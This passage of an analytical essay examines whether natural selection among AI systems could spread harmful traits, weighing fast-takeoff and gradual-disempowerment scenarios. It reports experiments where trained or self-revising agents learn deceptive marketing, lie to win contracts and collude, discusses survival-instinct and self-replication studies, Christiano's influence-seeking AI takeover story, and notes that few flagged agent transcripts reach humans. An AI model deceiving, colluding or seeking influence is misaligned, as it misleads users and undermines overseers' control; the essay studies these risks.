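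Some of the headline figures are easy to misread. The 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts under the second method was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract also pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that Llama, trained by the first method, won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model. The 14.0% rise comes from the second method, while deceptive marketing rose by 5.7% under the first.

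El and Zou trained one model and did not evolve a population. They discarded losing messages, but no model left more descendants than another. The experiment does suggest how training could produce harmful variants for selection to act on. If a company trained a model to please customers and outsold its rivals, other companies might copy its methods and spread the deception along with them. El and Zou did not test whether competition between companies would spread deception this way.

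### What happens when agents revise themselves?

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its actual abilities. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who also saw the profiles and counted false claims. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

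This single revision made agents much more successful. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, while the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Ying and colleagues call this the spontaneous emergence of deception. But before revising their instructions, the models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so revision strengthened an existing habit.

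They also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. The experiment didn't test this, because each agent revised itself once and left no copies. A test would need a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers, and several generations in which the more successful bidders left more copies.

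The experiment also provides little evidence about how honest bidders would do. In one version, the researchers steered the revision towards honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, but by the paper's measure it still made more than five distinct false claims per session. Strategies steered towards deception transferred better to new scenarios. After learning in one scenario, Qwen won all its bids in nine others if steered towards deception, and 67% of them if steered towards honesty. But the client couldn't check claims against the profiles, and the simulation left out much of the damage lying can do to a bidder's reputation over time.

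*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that adapt by reading a record of their earlier results. The researchers trained versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on maths problems, then gave them easy problems that they could usually solve without the tool. After five rounds, the share of hard problems on which one version used the tool had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 45%.

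This change wasn't in the agent's interest, although Han and colleagues describe such changes as a turn towards self-interested strategies. Using the tool took 0.5 units more than reasoning without it, while a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units. By these figures, the agent's average return on a hard problem fell from about 2.5 units to 2.0. The agent had probably learned a habit that suited easy problems and carried it over to hard ones.

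In another test, eight agents chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while the other agents kept what they had. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the more effective training method at first reduced it from 77% to 36%. But the agents could see one another's results, and successful collusion encouraged others to join. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and it often almost disappeared.

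This is closer to evolution because a behaviour spread through a group, and imitation can be enough for selection, as it was with web browsers. But I would describe it as self-revision with imitation, because the same eight agents stayed throughout, each used the shared record to decide what to do next, and no agent design gained or lost copies. Experience also didn't always erode alignment, since failed collusion made the agents follow their training more closely.

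### What has nobody tested yet?

Several recent experiments come close to testing whether selection favours self-preservation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they could reproduce, share energy or kill one another for it, without telling them to survive. It examined how existing models behave, not how many generations of selection would change them. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of agents' actions under moderate survival pressure, but disappeared when all the agents survived and competed for mates instead. The paper attributes this behaviour to what the models had learned from human writing. Any test of selection for self-preservation would have to separate the effects of selection from those of human writing, probably with a neutral condition like Pilgrim and colleagues'.

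*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) trained a single system by rewarding it for freeing storage space, which could then hold copies of the system. This rewarded something close to survival, but it selected among the actions of one system. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) used a population of small neural networks that gathered resources and made mutated copies of themselves, with no reward set by the researchers, but these networks were far simpler than language models. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives language-model agents limited energy and lifespans and lets them reproduce. It may be the nearest thing to the missing experiment, although offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits rather than final goals.

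There is less evidence on goal stability. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) let agents edit written statements of their own values as they worked. On a preliminary reading, the statements became longer and more specific to the task, and performance differences between agents with different starting values were about a third as large as when the values stayed fixed. This could be value drift, but it came from agents revising themselves rather than from inheritance. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) did involve inheritance over several generations, and some of its populations set their own mutation rate to zero, much like the locked copies in Harris's model. But exact copying does not solve the problem of keeping goals stable through a redesign.

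The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats as open the more basic question of whether repeated selection for usefulness makes agents less safe when nobody is attacking them and the candidates are otherwise harmless. Self-replication tests don't answer this either, because they measure whether a model can copy itself, not which copies would spread.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether selection favours self-preservation or goal stability among capable AI agents over many generations in an open setting. A sealed simulation could run for many generations, but its designers would have to decide what agents can do and what kills them. A fully open test would require releasing self-copying agents into the world, which even Boudry wants to ban.

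## Would selection have time to act in a fast takeoff?

When Pilgrim and colleagues charged their agents for every token, one founder's descendants took over most of the populations within 25 rounds. A fast takeoff might end in fewer rounds, so the two main stories about how AI could overtake humans partly conflict. In the story that goes back to Good, one system improves itself so quickly that it leaves the others behind. If it becomes a singleton, it can stop other designs from competing, and selection ends, leaving whatever goals that system has. In the evolutionary story, many designs improve side by side, and selection keeps acting on them because none can suppress the rest.

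Earlier selection would matter even in a fast takeoff, because the winner would come from the designs that people had kept and copied until then. The race would also act like a single, severe round of selection. If skipping safety checks shortens every redesign, a project that skips them is more likely to win, and people may have no later chance to favour more careful projects.

### The case for a single winner

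Yudkowsky argued for a single winner in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. People have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years, but the brains doing the improving have stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign itself would also get better at making improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction kept dying out while each neutron led to slightly less than one new neutron on average, but it grew by itself once that average rose slightly above one. A small advance in AI might likewise allow AI to keep improving without human researchers.

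Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but the two species differ enormously in what they can do. He concluded that a modest improvement in design can bring a huge gain in power. The comparison is weaker evidence about speed, because modern humans lived for well over a hundred thousand years before they built cities.

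Bostrom put a similar argument into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the design effort going into it divided by its recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to improve. In one version, outside researchers contribute a constant effort, the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. If I is intelligence as a multiple of its starting level, and the two sources of effort start out equal, then:

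dI/dt = (1 + I) · I / k

Here k sets the time scale. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) writes that intelligence in Bostrom's model takes seven and a half months to double. It reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before month 18, when the formula makes it infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail at some point, but it might hold long enough for one system to get far ahead.

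Accelerating growth also widens the gaps between competitors. Suppose the leader's ability is proportional to 1/(18 − t), where t is the time in months, and a rival follows the same curve three months later. At first the leader is 17% ahead. After a year it is 50% ahead, after 17 months it is four times as capable, and three days before month 18 it is about 31 times as capable. If both instead doubled their ability every six months, a leader with the same three-month lead would stay 41% ahead.

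A singleton therefore becomes more likely if growth keeps accelerating, not just if it is fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power.

### The case for many competitors

Hanson doubted that one project could advance faster than the rest of the world combined. He thought intelligence was mostly a large collection of useful tools and pieces of knowledge, which different projects would develop separately and then trade or copy. A project that kept to itself would have to develop on its own what other projects could get from each other.

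Hanson also argued from economic history. Growth sped up enormously after people took up farming, and again after the Industrial Revolution. He estimated that another jump of the same size would make the world economy double in a week to a month, instead of about 15 years. But the first farmers and the first factory owners didn't take over the world, because other people copied them. He could therefore expect both extremely fast growth and continued competition. This may be the most favourable setting for natural selection, since many rivals would go through a great many generations in a short time.

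Yudkowsky replied that AI projects with different designs couldn't easily swap parts, and that a leading project would have little reason to share its best discoveries. Later events partly support each side. Modern AI has needed vast amounts of data, computing and staff, which fits Hanson's picture better than a breakthrough by one small team. The leading companies were also close together in March 2026, when Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in chatbot ratings based on people's votes (Stanford HAI, 2026). On the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. But these ratings cover released chatbots, and an unreleased model that is good at AI research could give its owner a much larger lead.

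Companies now guard their research carefully. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described this as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Yudkowsky was right that a leader would try to stop its discoveries from reaching other projects, and if rivals could have used the redacted information, Hanson was right that discoveries can transfer.

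### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

Thorstad questions whether intelligence would grow explosively. The singularity hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most versions of the hypothesis assume even faster growth, and Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

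Past acceleration isn't enough to show that growth will keep accelerating. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. But growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s, less than one. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more effort into semiconductor research as its productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

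This is good evidence against assuming that each improvement will make the next one easier. It doesn't show that AI progress must slow down, because AI could supply the extra research effort itself. If a model does the work of a thousand researchers and its successor does the work of ten thousand, progress could speed up even while ideas become several times harder to find. The pace depends on whether research effort grows quickly enough to make up for the harder ideas.

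Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion are more reassuring about Yudkowsky's scenario than about Hendrycks's. Without an explosion, no company is likely to get far ahead of the others in a few months, so designs would keep competing for many more generations. That would give people more time to notice and correct harmful traits, but also give selection more time to spread them.

### How many generations does selection need?

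A design's odds are its share of the population divided by everyone else's share. If a design produces 1 + s times as many copies per generation as its rivals, its odds multiply by 1 + s each time. To go from a share p₀ to a share p₁, it therefore needs this many generations:

n = ln( [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ) / ln(1 + s)

A design that grows from 1% to 99% of the population increases its odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. A 5% advantage multiplies those odds by 1.05 each generation, so the change takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.05), or about 188 generations.

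How long selection takes depends on what counts as a generation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. That is roughly one every six weeks, though they may not form a single line of descent. Writing a new prompt or lightly retraining a model can take a day or less.

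| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | If each takes six weeks | If each takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 188 | 22 years | 6 months |
| 20% | 50 | 6 years | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 13 | 18 months | 2 weeks |
| 900% | 4 | 6 months | 4 days |

A design that starts as one copy in a million needs only about twice as many generations as one that starts as one in a hundred. But a new design can die out by chance while it is still rare. Suppose the number of copies each copy leaves varies randomly around the average, following a Poisson distribution, and the rest of the population is stable. A design that starts as a single copy with a 5% advantage then has about a 9% chance of lasting, compared with about 80% for one with a 100% advantage.

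The formula also covers only the spread of a design that already exists. If a complicated trait required ten improvements, each giving a 5% advantage, and each had to spread before the next appeared, the trait would take about 1,900 generations to evolve. Overlapping improvements would shorten this, but in a short takeoff selection is much more likely to choose between existing designs than to build a new one in small steps.

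### Would there be only a handful of generations?

One objection to the evolutionary argument is that an AI would go through only a few redesigns before it became superintelligent. An AI that can build its own successor is presumably at least as good at AI design as the best humans. It would build a successor only if the new AI would be much smarter, and it would probably build just one. Selection would then act over only a handful of generations, while people and AIs both tried hard to keep the goals they wanted.

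For major redesigns, the table supports this objection. A six-month takeoff with a new model every six weeks would have about four generations, so a design would need roughly a tenfold advantage in each to go from a 1% share to 99%. If each AI built only one successor and had no rivals, there would be no selection, however many generations there were. The AI's goals might still change by accident in a redesign, but there would be no competing version to spread instead.

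One reply is that AI generations may be short and advantages large. With daily generations and a 100% advantage, a design could take over in two weeks. Prompts and lightly retrained models could go through about 180 daily rounds in six months, which is nearly enough for a variant with a 5% advantage to take over. Retrained models may have less time, because they become outdated when a new major model replaces the one they came from. If that happens every six weeks, a variant has about 42 daily rounds and needs an advantage of about 25% to take over. Written instructions and notes can carry over to the new model, so selection on them could continue for longer.

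Some traits are more likely than others to give a large advantage. An agent that does the same work for half the money might well double its market share each round. A slightly stronger tendency to avoid being switched off probably wouldn't help nearly as much. At a 1% advantage, a trait needs more than 900 generations to spread from 1% to 99% of the population. In a short takeoff, selection would therefore act strongly on ability and only weakly on most goals.

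Goals could still spread along with ability. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene becomes common because it sits near a useful one, even if it does nothing useful itself. If the most capable AI design happened to value flattering people, flattery would become common as that design spread rapidly, even though flattery had contributed nothing to its success. The dominant goals would then depend largely on how developers had trained that design, and partly on luck.

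A fast takeoff also needn't have fewer generations than a slow one, because the number of generations depends on how much each one improves on the last. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and note that Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. If, for illustration, far surpassing human ability took another 100 points, it would take 100 generations at one point per version, whether the takeoff lasted ten years or ten weeks. At 20 points per version, it would take five.

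The handful objection therefore depends on AI improving in large steps. If it improves in small steps, a fast takeoff could include as many rounds of selection as a slow one, but give people much less time to correct what was spreading.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude at least did large chunks under close direction, but it didn't operate fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

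These figures come from Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so a shared tendency to overrate AI's contribution could affect both steps.

AI leading more of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. By November, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR was confident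 that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speedup to AI but considered this figure uncertain.

The estimate warrants caution. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the tests cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said AI made them around 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

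Even a real doubling wouldn't mean that the process had become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing. It works much like Yudkowsky's reactor, because the feedback has to exceed a threshold of one. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of ability) × (points of ability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

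Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The first quantity is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so one more point on the Epoch index must increase research productivity by more than about 15%.

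Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scored 16 points lower. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers weren't clearly above zero, but engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The product of the three quantities is then a little under 0.6, so progress would slow if outside inputs stopped growing.

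The fourfold estimate was probably too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true figure for that period may have been lower. But 9% is an average, and the benefit of each extra point seems to be increasing. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

METR's later findings make it riskier to assume that the feedback will stay below the threshold, but they don't contradict this calculation, since Anthropic was still adding computing power while its progress sped up. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

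Acceleration could also be brief. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total by at most half. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that help pick apples, which are useful while low-hanging fruit remains. This resembles Thorstad's fishing pond, except that the robots might also learn to reach higher branches.

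Alternatively, progress might accelerate only in narrow abilities, such as writing code and solving well-defined mathematical problems. An AI could become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running factories, winning allies or commanding an army. Its owner might lead in AI research for years without being able to suppress rivals in other areas, so competition would continue.

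Some forecasts are much faster. Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Under the odds formula, Claude will lead 99% of the work by about June 2027 if its odds of leading a task keep growing as fast as they did when its share rose from 1% to 26% in six months. But two measurements are very weak evidence for a curve, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

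### Who would do the selecting?

AI development inside a company remains a breeder scenario as long as people direct the research, however quickly new models appear. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly by assisting researchers, and CNA reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Doubling the pace of progress with AI at this level would give breeders more generations per year without replacing them.

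The word "leads" allows for a gradual change, though. A researcher might ask Claude to improve a training method, and Claude might try fifty versions, reject forty-nine, and recommend the remaining one, which the researcher would approve. If this happened often, AI would do most of the selecting, even though people would still make the final decision.

At Anthropic, people can directly inspect little of this activity. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and only about 50 reached a human. These monitors look for dangerous actions, so they might never flag a harmless-looking choice between two model designs.

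Many of those 30,000 agents presumably share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and notes, so there are fewer than 30,000 competing designs. If one model began choosing its own successors, its owner might have a huge number of agents but only one lineage. Selection would then depend on rivals at other companies. With half a dozen major developers, luck and business decisions could matter more than small differences in fitness.

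Customers would also have less influence over models that companies use internally before release. They can't reject a model they have never seen, even if it has already helped to build the next one. Their spending still affects development indirectly, because a company that earns more can buy more computing and train more models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their theory but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. If those improvements became self-sustaining, several generations of AI could pass before customers could choose between them.

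## Could humans lose their dominant place without any AI seizing it?

If no company gets a decisive lead, customers, voters and shareholders will keep choosing between AI systems for years, and humans could lose their dominant place through those choices. A firm, army or government that relies on AI may outperform one that relies on people, so influence could shift to AI even if every system obeyed its owner. Hendrycks described the pressure on each firm and army to delegate to AI, and other writers have examined how this could affect a whole society.

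Suppose two companies start out the same size. AI makes 80% of the decisions at one and 20% at the other, and the first grows by 8% a year while the second grows by 3%. AI's share of decisions, weighted by company size, rises from 50% to 68% in 30 years, even though neither company changes how it works. If the slower company copies the faster one's methods in year ten, the share jumps to 80% at once. Imitation can therefore shift influence much faster than differences in growth can.

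### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. The paper calls the effect of this dependence implicit alignment, and says it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

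In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. People earn money by producing things and spend it on what they want, so companies have a reason to supply those things. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Some workers could lose out before AI could replace them. A law firm that expects AI to draft its contracts in five years might stop training junior lawyers now, and would then have nobody but AI to do the drafting.

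A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to give them something in return. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can listen less to their citizens. AI could supply the police, soldiers and clerks as well as the revenue. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI soldiers that always obeyed would remove that check on whoever commanded them.

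The argument about culture is also evolutionary. Ideas, customs and stories compete to spread, and until now they have needed human hosts. Communities whose beliefs did them enough harm tended to lose out to other communities, and the beliefs disappeared with them. An idea that spread mainly between AI systems wouldn't face that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues cite as an early example "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, would adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the spreading out of curiosity, so this is only weak evidence of culture evolving without us.

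### Richer but with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live better than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending directs 70 of them. Later the economy produces 2,000 units and people's spending directs 140. People are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 70% to 7%. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making and sharing their art than ever before but little influence on the states around them.

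In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. This could happen if AI-run companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might still be nearly free, because it takes little land.

A state can keep companies in check by regulating them, but companies can also influence the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes. A remedy in one part of society can also worsen problems in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then rely for money on a government that no longer depended on them.

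### What spreads in each account

Christiano described a similar drift in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay with two linked stories. In one, society gets what it can measure, because trial and error is good at raising numbers such as profit or reported satisfaction, and AI makes it far more powerful. A police force that wants fewer complaints could prevent crime, but it could also suppress complaints or hide its failures. Selection here acts on methods and keeps those that improve the measured result.

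In the other story, selection acts on AI systems. Training searches through a huge number of policies (ways of choosing what to do), and some might seek influence for its own sake. These would score well in training because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures that left the AI systems in control. Christiano finds it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but says he doesn't know how often.

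In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. Automated mining, construction and manufacturing companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone else. They sell people cheap goods for years, so it is hard to show in court that they do any harm. Eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

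Critch retells the story with engineers automating their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to avoid being left behind, but the ending stays the same. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which will still get there if one person wanders off for a moment. Fixing or closing a single company would not be enough to stop the process, because others would take over its role.

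In Critch's account, selection acts on firms, and the ones that produce fastest survive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the main thing that spreads is the practice of using AI for work that people used to do. Companies, ministries and households can copy this practice from one another, so it can spread even though none of them has offspring. This makes the paper's argument the least dependent on evolutionary theory, and harder to answer by pointing out that companies don't evolve as animals do.

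### Does it happen if every system obeys?

Christiano's influence-seeking systems clearly don't obey their owners. Critch's companies are a less obvious case of disobedience, because their real objectives lie in trained networks that nobody understands, and their boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. But a company whose AI truly served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as efficiently, so automation alone doesn't explain why the shareholders would lose.

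Shareholders might not stop an automated company because they can't judge what it is doing for them, or because the harm falls on everybody. Each shareholder gains when her own company pumps more water, even if all the companies together drain the supply. Governments exist partly to solve problems like that, so Critch's ending requires them to fail too. He argues that countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind.

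*Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to describing how humans could lose control of AI systems that obey them. Each AI does what its owner asks, but owners who want to stay in business have to ask for whatever keeps them competitive. An owner can still overrule her AI, but doing so puts her at a greater disadvantage as more of her rivals follow their AIs' advice. Once rejecting the advice would ruin her, she is no longer the one deciding, even if her contract gives her the final say.

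Giving people a formal role in a decision may also make little difference. In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in another people retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both versions, a false alarm starts a catastrophic war.

### Owners, workers, customers and voters

The most obvious reply is that humans own the companies and the computers. If AI makes these more productive, the owners get richer, and obedient systems will hand over the profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live well this way for a time, but cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old assets may not be enough, though this is less worrying for people who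 own AI companies, since they hold the new ones.

Christiano describes a more serious version of the problem, in which investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking it has worked. Owners keep their influence only if they can tell whether others followed their instructions. Most people also own very little capital, so ownership could keep a few humans in charge while nearly everyone else lost influence.

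**Comparative advantage**, the principle behind trade between unequal partners, could keep human work worth paying for while computers are scarce, but how much it pays depends on how scarce they are. Suppose an AI can do 20 hours of human bookkeeping in one hour of computer time. If that computer hour could earn $1,000 in drug research, using it for bookkeeping gives up $50 for every human hour it replaces, so a human bookkeeper can charge up to $50 an hour. If people build so many computers that an extra hour earns only $20 in its best use, the bookkeeper can charge at most $1 an hour.

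Present wages may give little warning of such a fall. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Even a good wage protects a person's income better than her influence, because a well-paid worker may have no say in what the economy is for.

Companies also need customers, but those customers don't have to be human. A mine can sell to a factory that makes mining machines. Human owners would normally object to an economy that only supplied itself, because they want dividends. But a company that pays dividends grows more slowly than an equally profitable one that reinvests everything, so competition favours companies that reinvest everything if the law allows them to exist without owners who can demand a payout. Governments could forbid such companies, and limits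 on what AI may own are among the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

The best protection may be political, because people without jobs still have an equal vote, and legislators can tax AI, restrict it or reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will depend on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what those laws mean. Their comparison with oil states only partly supports their argument, since Norway became a major oil exporter and remained a democracy. But Norway still needed human soldiers and officials, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

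Competition between countries limits what voters can achieve, and Christiano expects states that slow AI down to fall behind quickly. How far they fall behind depends on how much growth they give up. If restrictions on AI cut a country's growth from 3% a year to 2%, its economy would be 18% smaller after 20 years than without them, which a rich country could bear. But if an unrestricted rival with an economy of equal size grew at 13% a year while the country stayed at 3%, the country's economy would be less than a sixth the size of its rival's after 20 years. The country would then struggle to defend itself, so a moderate restriction might last only if rivals agreed to a similar one.

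### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In his view, they include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. Workers who expect AI to replace them might organize against it long before it can do their jobs. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, which may never arrive.

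Jedlička is right that a trend needn't continue just because each step looks profitable. But his criticism is somewhat unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses resistance at length. The paper proposes mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures. It predicts that most limits on AI will be temporary, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more reason companies have to get around it. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks most of them will be badly aimed. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

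### How far has delegation gone?

AI use is spreading steadily. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a US Census question. Larger companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

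The rewards of delegating work to AI are less clear. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The argument from competition holds only if companies that delegate more do better than those that delegate less. So far, many of the companies that delegate more seem to produce more without gaining much, which should weaken the pressure on their rivals to do the same.

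AI may already be reducing employment for some workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This would fit with companies having stopped training people for work they planned to automate, although the figure doesn't establish the reason.

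None of these numbers measures whether people or AI make the decisions. A company where employees use a chatbot to polish emails counts as an adopter, even though its managers have handed no decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised, which would be much better evidence of who decides. People have delegated the most to AI in AI development, where people at Anthropic already inspect very little of what the company's agents do.

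### Could humans and AI become one individual?

In a 2025 article in PNAS, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, with neither displacing the other. They compare this to the way an archaeon and a bacterium joined to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of such a merger in people's dependence on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on whom people meet and where they work. Humans might provide reproduction and energy, while AI handled information.

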